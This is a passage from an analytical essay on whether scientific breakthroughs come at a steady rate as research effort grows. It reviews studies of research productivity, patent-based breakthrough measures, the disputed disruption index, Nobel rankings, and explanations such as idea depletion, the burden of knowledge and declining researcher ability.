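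They also object that the paper measures progress differently from field to field. Crop yields and life expectancy both rose along fairly straight lines, but the paper uses percentage gains for crops and absolute gains for life expectancy. An analyst who picks whichever scale makes past progress look steady in each field will always find that research productivity falls as the number of researchers grows. According to Guzey and colleagues, productivity in the medical research would have fallen only 1.9-fold if measured by percentage gains, and would have risen slightly on a logarithmic scale, where each further year of life takes more ideas than the last.

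Bloom and colleagues have a good defence for measuring progress in percentages. Many theories of economic growth predict that a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, and the paper set out to test that prediction, which fails however an idea is defined. For medicine, they point out that American life expectancy has risen by a steady 1.8 years a decade since 1950 while incomes grew exponentially, so years of life seem the natural unit. Guzey and colleagues reply that life expectancy rose about twice as fast before 1950, which makes the steady trend less convincing. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark, and adds that innovations naturally do less for people's well-being as people get richer.

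The objection is strongest for chips, because they improved so much. Crop yields rose by only about 80 per cent between 1969 and 2009, so counting bushels instead of percentages would reduce the fall in corn's research productivity from 52-fold to about 29-fold, which is still very large. Total factor productivity has roughly tripled since the 1930s, so the fall for the whole economy would still be about 14-fold on an absolute scale, instead of 41-fold.

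Whether the extra researchers made up for the growing difficulty depends on whether progress is measured in percentage or absolute terms. American progress slowed by a factor of 1.8 in percentage terms but became about 1.7 times as fast in absolute terms, which would mean the growth in research more than offset the difficulty. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that total factor productivity grows by roughly constant amounts, which would make the absolute scale the natural one for the economy. For chips, the percentage scale seems more sensible, because an extra two thousand transistors would nearly have doubled the capacity of a chip in 1971 but would make no noticeable difference to one today. Neither scale directly measures how many times researchers changed what a field could do.

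### Are inventions scarcer, or do they add less to growth?

Bloom and colleagues infer the output of ideas from economic growth or some measure of performance, so they can't distinguish a good invention that nobody adopts from no invention. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separately examine how many patents firms get from their research and how much firms grow when they patent more.

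To do this, they linked American patents to confidential census records of employers for 1977 to 2021. The panel covers the staff, pay, sales and patents of nearly all private American firms outside farming. The patent series stops with applications made in 2016 because the patent office takes years to decide on some applications. They measured research effort by survey figures on research spending and, because the surveys are skewed toward large manufacturers, also by the wages that firms paid in research laboratories and in offices that do professional or management work. They adjusted spending for consumer prices instead of researchers' pay. Pay has risen faster than prices, so patents per effective researcher would have grown more than the patents per dollar that they reported.

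Patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s. The ratio fell among publicly listed firms, as earlier studies had found. But these firms' share of American patents dropped from 63 to 55 per cent over the period, so studies limited to them miss a growing part of invention.

Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patenting changes when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, a 10 per cent rise in a firm's research spending went with about 2.5 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s with nearly 5 per cent more. Doubling research spending still went with much less than double the patents, but returns had improved. They also tested for a general decline in patenting after allowing for each firm's research, and found a significant and lasting decline in only two of 18 versions of the test. However, one of those two is the most direct comparison,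 between patents granted and research spending.

More patents need not mean more discoveries, because firms may patent smaller ideas or take out patents mainly to keep competitors away. Fort and colleagues therefore counted how often other firms' later patents cite each one. They also counted breakthrough patents, which they define as the top 5 per cent of all American patents since 1836, scored on how much their wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Citations per research dollar rose. Breakthrough patents per dollar surged during the personal-computer and internet boom, then dropped, but finished above their starting level. According to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, which relied on an earlier version of the study, firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar as in 1977. This comparison leaves out the rise and fall in between, which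 suggests one very productive new field more than a steady improvement in research.

Growth in sales per worker is harder to explain. Research spending nearly tripled over the period and patents per dollar rose by half, so patents must have increased about fourfold, yet growth stayed fairly flat. If patents were still worth as much as before, growth should have risen. But Fort and colleagues found that the link between patents and growth within firms became stronger. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster in the first five years of their data, and 3.7 points faster in 2012 to 2017. The part of growth that patents do not explain rose until the early 1990s and then steadily declined.

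The stronger link suggests that patents have kept their value to the firms that own them. It is weaker evidence about their value to the economy, because a firm can gain sales by taking them from a rival, which leaves total sales unchanged. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from one another's inventions than they used to, perhaps because the largest companies have become better at shutting out competitors. They also accept that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and be getting scarcer.

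The Asterisk essay attributes most of the slowdown to markets. In its hypothetical example, agricultural researchers keep developing better seeds but farmers don't buy them, so yields stagnate however good the research is. It also cites a study by Ryan Decker and colleagues, which found that individual firms were raising their productivity as fast as before but that less productive firms had gained market share. On this account, adding researchers won't restore growth, because the obstacle is getting inventions adopted.

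Both explanations fit the American growth figures, but they imply different things about the interval between breakthroughs. If Bloom and colleagues are right, each advance now takes much more work, and the growth in research has offset most of the increase. If Fort and colleagues are right, an invention takes no more research than it did in 1977, and three times as much research should have produced inventions faster. Patents are the more direct measure of invention, but their value can change with patent law and business habits. The count of breakthrough patents is also too uneven to show that important inventions are arriving steadily faster.

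### Where the extra researchers came from

Under either explanation, the pace of discovery has depended on a research workforce that grew much faster than the population. In Bloom and colleagues' measure, the effective number of researchers depends on how many workers a country has and what share of its income goes to research. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the American population grew a little less than 2.5-fold, while research effort grew 23-fold. Most of the increase therefore came from the share of income spent on research, which rose nine- or tenfold, partly because these figures count spending on software and entertainment as research.

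The research workforce has grown similarly worldwide. UNESCO's 2021 science report counted nearly 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018. Their number had grown by 13.7 per cent since 2014, or a little over 3 per cent a year, while the world's population grew by about 1 per cent a year. About two-thirds of the growth therefore came from a larger share of people doing research.

The share of workers doing research cannot rise forever. If it starts at 1 per cent and grows by 3 per cent a year, it reaches 4 per cent after 47 years and would exceed the entire workforce after about 156. Education has a similar limit, because a country can make the shift to sending most young people to university only once, and longer study leaves them less time to work. Charles Jones argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) that rising education, a growing share of people in research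 and better use of talent have kept American growth above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. He says all three can continue for some time, because many potential inventors in China and India, and many women, have been kept out of research. Once they stop, only population growth can increase the number of researchers.

With β at 3.1, if American research effort grew by only 1 per cent a year rather than 4.3, a 15 per cent improvement in technology would eventually take 43 years instead of about ten. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years, so effort must double that often to keep growth constant, but it has doubled only about every 16 years. They suggest slower growth in research may have contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity since the early 2000s.

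A shrinking population would be worse. Women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average, and Jones shows in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) that living standards would stop rising if the world's population kept falling. This is because a workforce that shrinks at a steady rate can only ever do a limited amount of research. Suppose effort has grown by 4.3 per cent a year for a long time and then starts to fall by 1 per cent a year. All the research done after the peak would equal 100 years of work at peak staffing. Past research amounts to about 23 such years, so cumulative research could never exceed 5.3 times its level at the peak. With β at 3.1, technology would stop about 70 per cent above its level at the peak, enough for fewer than four further improvements of 15 per cent. Under Rescher's law, with one breakthrough for each doubling of cumulative effort, the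 field would make only two more breakthroughs.

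## Have breakthroughs themselves arrived at a steady rate?

Chip density and crop yields are only indirect evidence about the time between breakthroughs. Measuring it directly means deciding what counts as a breakthrough and then counting them. Most studies that have tried this find that the number of breakthroughs has grown far more slowly than the number of researchers. Their results differ on whether the number per decade has stayed level, risen or moved in waves, partly because each study defines a breakthrough differently.

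### Scientists, elements and drugs

Rescher's logarithmic law predicts that a field whose staff grows at a constant percentage rate will produce first-rate work at a steady rate. In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. He measured effort by manpower and returns by the number of first-rate contributors rather than first-rate discoveries. The logarithmic law fitted both sciences except in their early phases, where a square-root law fitted better. Mathematics followed the same pattern as physics, which is hard to reconcile with Rescher's explanation that progress requires ever more powerful instruments, since mathematicians don't need them.

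The law also described the long run much better than any particular decade. If it held exactly, every 10 per cent rise in cumulative effort would bring the same number of first-rate contributors. Wagner-Döbler found that this number fluctuated strongly and concluded that science advances in cycles.

He also found that returns grew more slowly when the standard was higher, while the output of new formulas, theorems and axioms grew at least in proportion to effort. Similarly, the number of scientific papers per author stayed around two for a century and has recently risen, according to *science is getting harder*, a post on the Progress Forum. Counting theorems or papers would therefore give no sign that discovery has become harder.

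What counts as a discovery is much clearer for chemical elements. In the 2018 Slate Star Codex post *Is Science Slowing Down?*, Alexander cites them as data that are "easy to measure and hard to fake", and says that the number discovered has risen in a straight line. Chemists knew little more than a dozen elements before phosphorus was discovered around 1670, and they now recognise 118, so they have added a new one about every three years on average. The effort behind each has grown enormously. One man found phosphorus in his own urine. To make element 117, one team shipped an unstable isotope of berkelium from Tennessee to Russia, where others mounted it on titanium film and bombarded it with a rare isotope of calcium. Theorists around the world then searched the data for signs that the element had existed for a few milliseconds.

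Alexander doesn't say how many chemists were looking for elements at each date, so his example can't show how closely effort and difficulty offset each other. The discoveries are also similar in kind but not in importance. Phosphorus is used in products from matches to fertiliser, whereas element 117 decays too quickly to have any use.

Bloom and colleagues' figures for research effort and approvals per researcher imply that annual approvals of new drugs grew by about 2.5 per cent a year between 1970 and 2015. At that rate, they triple in 44 years. Research effort grew by 6 per cent a year, so approvals would have grown by 3 per cent a year under a square-root law and would not have grown under a logarithmic law.

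However, the result depends heavily on the final year. If effort grew at its average rate throughout, the interval between new drugs was slightly longer in 2007 than in 1970, but by 2014 it was almost two-thirds shorter than in 1970. Productivity was already falling before these figures begin. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* reproduces a chart by Jack Scannell in which approvals per billion dollars of research spending drop dramatically from 1950 onward.

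### How scientists rank Nobel discoveries

Most new drugs and elements change little, so the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen studied discoveries that had won a Nobel prize. In 2018 they asked physicists, chemists and life scientists to compare pairs of prizewinning discoveries in their own fields and choose the more important one. A physicist might choose between the Compton effect, which won in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often the scientists chose each decade's discoveries over those of other decades.

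Physicists rated work from the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape, above work from later decades. Chemists and life scientists rated work from the second half of the century above work from the first, with no clear trend within the second half. Collison and Nielsen, quoted in ArtsJournal's *We’re Spending More On Scientific Research But Are We Getting Less*, concluded that by scientists' own judgement the most important breakthroughs come "at a near-constant rate". That conclusion combines a decline in physics with a rise in the other two fields.

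The survey shows whether the best work of each decade has become better or worse, which is indirect evidence about the rate of breakthroughs. The number of prizes doesn't measure that rate, because each Nobel committee normally awards one prize a year in its field and would still do so if great discoveries became ten times as common. Suppose chemists in one decade make ten times as many discoveries as chemists in an earlier one, and the discoveries are just as good on average. The best discovery of the two decades combined will then come from the later one ten times out of eleven, by the same arithmetic as in Kortum's model of records, so scientists should prefer the later decade's prizewinners by a wide margin. *science is getting harder* makes the same argument in general terms, pointing out that the numbers of scientists and papers rose substantially between 1950 and 1980, yet chemists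 and life scientists rated the prizewinning work of those decades about equally.

This is good evidence that outstanding discoveries have become rarer relative to the number of scientists, but weaker evidence that their number per decade has stayed constant. Scientists may find it hard to compare discoveries from different branches of their field, and uncertain judgements pull every decade's score toward one half. They have also known the older discoveries since they were students, which may make those discoveries seem more fundamental.

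The survey stops at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had yet won a prize, Collison and Nielsen explain in an extract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). They consider this scarcity suggestive in itself. The committees have also been rewarding older work. According to *science is getting harder*, about 90 per cent of the papers behind each year's prizes were less than twenty years old before the 1970s, compared with about half by 2015.

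One explanation is that recent discoveries are less important. Another is that the committees have a backlog of worthy older work and want to honour the discoverers while they are alive. If so, prizes for discoveries made in the 1990s and 2000s will come later and fill the apparent gap. According to the post, the backlog is probably not the full explanation, because the committees can still move quickly when they think a discovery matters enough. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won in 2020 for gene editing with CRISPR, less than a decade after the main discoveries.

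### Breakthrough patents

Patents give a longer record with far more entries. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) analysed the text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. Like Fort and colleagues, they define a breakthrough as a patent whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, which suggests that other inventors took up something new.

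"Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run" compares patents by how much their wording overlaps, giving more weight to terms that were rare before the earlier patent appeared. "Alternating current" therefore counts heavily when Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent is compared with later patents, but very little when a 1990 General Motors ignition patent is. The paper then divides each patent's total similarity to patents from the following ten years by its total similarity to those from the previous five. It subtracts the average score for patents issued in the same year and classes the top 10 per cent of the whole collection as breakthroughs.

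A tenth of nine million patents is about 900,000, or more than 5,000 a year, so this standard is much lower than a Nobel committee's. It is also rough. Kelly and colleagues checked their scores against about 250 patents that appear on lists of historic inventions. By their scores, the average historic patent ranked above 74 per cent of all patents, compared with 54 per cent by citations, but the patents for pasteurisation and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth.

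The number of breakthroughs per head of the American population rose in three waves. The first lasted from 1870 to 1880, when inventors developed the telephone and electric lighting, and the second from 1920 to 1935, with advances in plastics and chemicals. The third began in 1985 with computing, genetics and telecommunications, and had not ended when the data stopped. If American research effort grew at the average rate that Bloom and colleagues estimate, it increased roughly eightfold during the fifty-year lull between the second and third waves.

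The lull may look deeper than it was, because the population nearly doubled in those fifty years. If breakthroughs per head fell by half, the number per year stayed about the same. But after 1985 the population and breakthroughs per head both rose, so the interval between breakthrough patents must have shortened. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a change in what people choose to patent could produce a false wave. When companies began to patent software in large numbers, early software patents would have seemed influential because so many similar ones followed.

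The index subtracts the average for each year of issue because language changes and the growing stock of patents makes every new one seem less novel. This subtraction would also remove any real decline that affected all patents equally. The index is therefore better at showing when breakthroughs clustered than whether the typical invention of 1990 was as important as that of 1890.

### The disruption index

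The most disputed evidence comes from citations. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021), a preprint of a study published in *Nature* in 2023, covers 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.5 million patents from 1976 to 2010. It uses citations to assess whether new work replaces the work it builds on or adds to it. If a discovery makes its predecessors obsolete, later scientists should cite the discovery and stop citing the predecessors.

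For each paper, they sort the papers of the next five years into three groups. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index is

(F − B) / (F + B + R)

and it runs from −1, when every later paper cites the references as well, to 1, when none does. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, the index is 40 divided by 100, or 0.4. If the references are more popular and 320 papers cite only them, the index falls to 0.1, though the new paper is no different.

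Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it displaced earlier proposals such as Linus Pauling's triple helix. Kohn and Sham's 1965 method for calculating electronic structure also won a Nobel prize, but it scores −0.22, because people who used it kept citing the theorems behind it. The method changed what scientists could do, so it is a breakthrough in the sense used here, but a count of highly disruptive papers would leave it out.

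Between 1945 and 2010, the average index fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Averages for patents also fell steeply. But Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant. Both can be true because the total number of papers grew so much. If a field publishes 10,000 papers a year, including 100 highly disruptive ones, and later publishes 100,000 a year, still with 100 highly disruptive ones, the average drops but highly disruptive papers still appear about twice a week.

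The constant number of highly disruptive papers matters more for the time between breakthroughs than the falling average does. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020, in which Li and co-authors found the same combination. The share of papers with a positive disruption index fell from nearly half to less than a fifth, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed stable.

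Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that the decline comes mostly from faulty records, which became rarer as the databases improved. If a database omits a paper's references, B and R are both zero, and the paper gets the highest possible score, 1, as soon as anybody cites it. Park and colleagues included 972,161 papers with this score in their averages, but a bug in plotting software hid them from the charts of the index's distribution. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost completely disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also looked up 100 papers and 100 patents listed without references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had some.

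Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics used a poor database for papers. About a fifth of the records they could check were editorials, obituaries, book reviews or books rather than research. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were also in the original study's database, which had references for 45 of them. The original study had excluded the other three. Even in the critics' own database, with every paper that lacked references removed, the average paper's disruptiveness fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

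Given the reply, the whole decline is unlikely to be an error, but the critics were right that records without references exaggerated it. After allowing for such records and for changes in citation habits, Park and colleagues found that the index fell by 0.082 in the original data. They compare this fall with the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning paper, but it is only about a fifth of the fall that the preprint reported in the physical and social sciences.

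The dispute has centred on average disruptiveness, but records without references could also distort the count of highly disruptive works. These records all get the highest possible disruption score, so they may make up a good part of that count. If their share of all records fell about as fast as the number of papers grew, their number would stay constant even if the number of real breakthroughs did not. The constant count is therefore weaker evidence of a steady rate of breakthroughs than it appears.

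Wu and colleagues list 105 studies of disruptiveness over time, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the list's five authors, but many of the studies are independent of them, and some don't use citations. One of these, by Bowen and co-authors, analyses the wording of American patents and finds that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Kelly and colleagues, who also used the wording of patents, found breakthroughs unusually common in the same period. Both findings can be right if the typical patent became less original while breakthroughs became more frequent. The list also includes exceptions to the decline, such as a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008 and, in a study with additional controls, stable disruption between 1995 and 2015.

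A high score does seem to identify important work. For *Innovation by Displacement*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) interviewed twenty scientists in five countries and examined ten breakthrough papers the scientists nominated. These papers averaged 0.58, compared with 0.10 for papers that won Nobel prizes. But Li and colleagues also found that displacement can take from months to decades. Watson and Crick's model replaced Pauling's within a year, while thirty years passed before simulated annealing, a method of finding good solutions to complicated problems, displaced the 1953 algorithm it came from. An index that covers only the five years after a paper's publication could miss breakthroughs that take longer to displace earlier work.

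Another citation study, by Chu and Evans, suggests that the intervals are getting longer. *Science is getting harder* reports that they tracked the 50 most cited papers in each field from year to year and found that the larger the field, the more of the 50 kept their places. If the number of new papers entering the list fell from ten a year to five, the average interval between them would double despite the extra researchers. On this measure, growth in a field might delay its next landmark. But scientists in a large field may simply agree on a few standard papers to cite, whatever they think of newer work, so the list may change more slowly than the science.

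### Should steady progress be the null hypothesis?

In a 2018 post, Alexander treats constant progress as the null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until the evidence overturns it, rather than counting breakthroughs more carefully. He finds it "almost inconceivable that it could ever be otherwise", and supports this by asking what would have happened if output had grown in proportion to the number of researchers.

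Experimental psychology, which grew ten-thousandfold, is one of his examples. Another is the American economy, which grew by about 2 per cent a year in 1930. If that rate had kept pace with the 25-fold rise in researchers, it would now be 50 per cent a year, and somebody who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned $50 million in 2018. Life expectancy at 65 was rising by about two years a decade in 1930. If that rate had risen in proportion to research effort, it would have reached ten years a decade by about 1955, and people would have stopped dying of old age.

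Alexander also considers ancient Greece, which he estimates had a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West. The Greeks measured the Earth, predicted eclipses and produced Euclid's geometry, and he doubts that modern scientists make a thousand times as many great discoveries. Shakespeare's England had about 1 per cent of the population of today's English-speaking countries, but it's hard to name a hundred living writers of his stature. The number of local marathons has risen from two in 1900 to more than 800, but the marathon record has not fallen any faster.

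These examples are persuasive evidence against proportional returns. The table shows how each would look under two other patterns. In the square-root column, output per year rises with the square root of the number of people, as the square-root law implies for a field that grows by a steady percentage.

| Example | Growth in people | Output if proportional | Output if it follows the square root | Output if constant |
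|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great insights in psychology, per generation | 10,000-fold | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Economic growth, per year | 25-fold | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| Rise in life expectancy at 65, per decade | 5-fold (implied) | 10 years | 4.5 years | 2 years |
| Great scientific discoveries, relative to ancient Greece | 1,000-fold | 1,000 times as many | 32 times as many | As many |
| Writers of Shakespeare's rank | 100-fold | 100 | 10 | 1 |

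Nearly every figure in the proportional column is absurd, but many in the square-root column are not. Modern scientists may well make 32 times as many great discoveries in a generation as the Greeks did, and there could be ten living writers as good as Shakespeare. A rise in life expectancy of four and a half years a decade would not have made anyone immortal. A thousand great insights per generation seems too many for psychology, but even 200 would mean that the interval between them had shrunk by a factor of twenty.

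The American economy has not grown by 10 per cent a year, which is evidence against square-root returns. But this evidence relies on measured growth, which has the difficulties over scale described earlier, and the absurdity of 50 per cent growth does not strengthen it. Marathon records are even weaker evidence. A record that fell 400 times as fast, or even twenty times as fast, would soon reach zero, so the limits of the human body rule out both patterns whatever is true of scientific discovery.

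Alexander's examples therefore don't establish that output stays constant, and they don't set a lower limit on it. Physicists' ratings of Nobel discoveries suggest that output at the highest level can fall while a field grows. A forecaster can reasonably start by assuming a constant interval between breakthroughs, because that assumption is simple and lies in the middle of the plausible range, but should revise it on fairly modest evidence.

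### Why breakthroughs are hard to count

Some lists of breakthroughs show a constant interval because of how they are compiled. A prize awarded once a year will always show one winner a year, and an introductory textbook has room for only so many great insights, however many the field produces. The length of such a list therefore doesn't measure the rate of discovery, but researchers can still use the list to see whether the quality of the entries has changed or how quickly new entries replace old ones.

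Lists of breakthroughs also depend on hindsight and the compiler's taste. Alexander concedes that Shakespeare's reputation has grown so large that people might not recognise his equal today. Generations of textbook writers have simplified old theories, named them after their discoverers and traced later work back to them. A recent theory still looks like the work of many people. A compiler may split it into several small advances or leave it out, and either choice changes the interval between listed breakthroughs.

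Delayed recognition makes recent breakthroughs look scarce on almost any list. If people typically need twenty years to recognise a breakthrough, a list compiled today will be missing many from the past two decades, and a reader may conclude that the field has slowed. Collison and Nielsen dealt with this by stopping at discoveries from the 1980s. Kelly and colleagues measured each patent's influence on later ones over ten years, which is fairer to recent patents but penalises inventions that took longer to catch on.

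The standard of importance can change as well. Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries* reviews several decades of physics prizes and finds only one for a discovery that challenged established theory, the finding in the late 1990s that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The rest went to new technologies or to work that extended existing theories. If only challenges to established theory count, physicists have waited decades between breakthroughs, though the Nobel committee has found work to honour every year. Someone compiling a list of breakthroughs who applied that strict standard to recent work and the committee's broader one to older work would find a slowdown produced only by the change in standard.

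Even a perfect list of breakthroughs would often be too short to show whether the rate was steady. Suppose a historian finds ten breakthroughs in one half-century and ten in the next. If breakthroughs arrive at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate in the second period runs from about 0.4 to 2.7 times the rate in the first. If the number of researchers quadrupled between the two periods, and the rate of breakthroughs grew with the square root of that number, the rate would have doubled. The historian could not rule this out, because a doubling falls within the interval.

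## Why does each further advance take more effort?

Research productivity can fall for several reasons, and figures on effort and growth don't show which ones are responsible. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a post on the Progress Forum, compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster. Cars may be harder to accelerate at higher speeds, but this one may also be climbing a hill or need engine repairs. The post argues that Bloom and colleagues only assumed that the whole decline came from ideas getting harder to find, since many combinations of causes would produce the same figures.

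In the idea production function, a cause of rising effort per advance can act through β (how quickly progress makes further progress harder) or through λ (how much a larger staff speeds up progress at any one moment). If research effort grows by 4.3 per cent a year and technology by 1.4 per cent, λ could be 1 and β 3.1, or λ could be 0.5 and β 1.5. Both pairs of values fit the same history, but they imply different results when a field suddenly hires or dismisses researchers.

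### Easy discoveries run out

Depletion, the simplest form of the low-hanging-fruit effect, means that each problem is harder than the last, however many people are working on it. If this is the only cause, doubling the number of researchers cuts the time to the next advance by about half. The field then reaches the harder problems sooner, but the extra researchers don't make those problems any harder.

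A new instrument or a new branch of the subject can also give a field new easy problems. In *Scientific stagnation*, Branwen thinks there is a strong case that progress follows an S-curve, rising quickly while a technology is young and levelling off as its possibilities run out. A series of such curves would look much like the three waves of breakthrough patents that Kelly and colleagues found, each of which came with new technologies. If so, adding researchers to an old field would produce less progress than moving them to a new one.

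### There is more to learn

Another possibility is that people must learn more before they can make discoveries, even though the discoveries themselves are no harder. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008) that inventors respond by training for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by specialising, which forces them to work in teams. The microprocessor is one of his examples. Ted Hoff conceived it and Stan Mazor helped him develop the idea, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

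Jones looked for these responses in American patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999, and it rose in all 36 technology categories. Solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents. Jones also found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors on a public website. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. These inventors were not a random sample, although the trend was similar when he controlled for differences in technology and team size.

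Teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields where each patent rested on a longer chain of earlier ones, but inventors in these fields were hardly any older at their first patent. Jones argues that people would avoid a field that required much longer training for the same income, so training times even out across fields and inventors cope with the extra knowledge by specialising more narrowly.

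If larger teams produced no better patents than smaller ones, the rise in team size cut output per inventor by about a quarter in 24 years. Longer training reduced output less, since two extra years of study take up only about 6 per cent of a 35-year career. Bloom and colleagues found that economy-wide research productivity fell by about 40 per cent between the 1980s and the 2000s, so the burden of knowledge could explain a good part of that fall but probably not all of it. Larger teams may produce better patents, in which case the burden of knowledge explains less of the fall.

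In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as the depletion of easy ideas. A growing population can keep progress going even though each person contributes less. New researchers speed up the next advance only after years of training, so a sudden expansion would have little effect at first.

The burden need not keep growing, because new knowledge can also replace old. Before Copernicus, an astronomer had to master a system of circles moving upon circles. The first Copernican model made worse predictions than the refined old one, but astronomers could improve it without most of that learning. Tools also reduce what people have to learn. For example, a programmer can use a computer without knowing how to make a chip. If Park and colleagues are right that new work now displaces less of what came before, the burden is now eased in this way less often.

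Scientists may also be older and teams larger because universities and grant committees have come to favour established people. That can't fully explain Jones's results, since he also found rising ages and team sizes among inventors at companies and government bodies, in America and abroad.

### Researchers pursue the same leads

When two groups make the same discovery at the same time, they do twice the work for one advance. This duplication lowers λ.

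How much duplicated work lowers λ depends on how researchers choose what to work on. Suppose a problem has 100 equally promising leads, only one of which is right, and a team can check one a month. A single team needs about 50 months on average to find the right one. Two teams that divide the list need about 25. If each team instead works through the whole list in its own random order without sharing results, they need about 34. If both follow the same order, they still need about 50.

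Random duplication does fairly little harm, wasting no more than about half of the teams' work however many join. Ten teams working in random order need about 9.6 months and twenty need about 5.3, so doubling a large staff still makes the search 1.8 times as fast. Duplication can explain a large and continuing fall in productivity only if researchers crowd into the same few leads. In Jones's model, inventors instead spread out because they expect to earn less in a crowded area.

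There is little direct evidence on duplication. Fort and colleagues found a link between firms' research spending and their patents in the 2010s that would correspond to a λ of about 0.5. But this may reflect firms funding their best projects first rather than duplication, and a comparison within firms misses duplication between rivals.

### Newcomers may be less able

If the people best suited to research are already doing it, a field can expand only by hiring people less suited to it. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

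Most of the estimated decline comes from the growth of higher education. The share of workers with a degree rose from about 10 to 37 per cent, and Ekerdt and Wu assume that those who would have gone to college in 1960 were more able on average than those who have joined them since. The share of graduates who became researchers fell, which slightly raised researchers' average ability.

Nobody measures research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. In surveys from the 2010s, researchers who left for other work had been earning about 8 per cent less than those who stayed. This suggests that researchers close to choosing other work are less able than the average researcher. The estimated decline in researchers' average ability depends mainly on the widening spread of earnings among graduates, which Ekerdt and Wu attribute entirely to selection. If pay became more unequal for other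 reasons, the decline was smaller than they estimate. They acknowledge this assumption, but point out that other influences could have narrowed the spread, making their estimate too low.

In an appendix updated in July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu estimate the decline at 52.6 per cent between 1960 and 2021, and add evidence that doesn't rely on pay. Scientists and engineers in a survey that began in 1997 had lower test scores than those in a survey that began in 1979, while other workers' scores did not change. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s also received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of each patent. A growing burden of knowledge would not explain the lower test scores, though Ekerdt and Wu point out that it could explain part of the difference in citations.

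Their 2024 paper also cites a Danish study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, in which the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially after the country expanded doctoral places. *Publish or Perish* (2023), an analysis of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that more able authors have longer careers and that young researchers are less able on average. Some weak recruits may therefore leave early, and a field's average ability might partly recover once it stops expanding.

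Ekerdt and Wu assume that the number of researchers grew by 2.6 per cent a year while their average ability fell by about 1.2 per cent a year. If technology grew at a steady rate, the fall in average ability would explain about 45 per cent of the fall in productivity per researcher. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a sixfold rise in the number of researchers, which would reduce that share to about 37 per cent. Either share is large, but it applies to their simple count of researchers. Bloom and colleagues' effective number of researchers already allows for some differences in ability.

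Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of β falls from 1.72 to 0.93 when they account for selection, assuming technology grows by 1.5 per cent a year. When β is 1, a fixed amount of research, adjusted for researchers' ability, adds the same absolute amount to technology every year. The lower estimate therefore suggests that ideas are about as hard to find as before in absolute terms, and that a given percentage gain takes more research because it is a larger absolute gain when the level of technology is higher.

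Researchers' average ability stops falling when the share of people in research stops rising, but depletion continues. If the population then grows by 1 per cent a year, Ekerdt and Wu's lower β implies long-run growth of 1.08 per cent a year instead of 0.58. A 15 per cent advance would then come about every 13 years instead of every 24.

### New work struggles to get noticed

A discovery can change a field only if other researchers notice it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that they are less likely to notice it as the field grows. Overloaded readers judge new papers by how they relate to famous ones, so authors stay close to familiar work. New ideas also compete for attention. They compare this to a sandpile, where a grain dropped at the right moment can start an avalanche across the whole pile, but grains dropped too quickly cause many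 small slides that interfere with one another.

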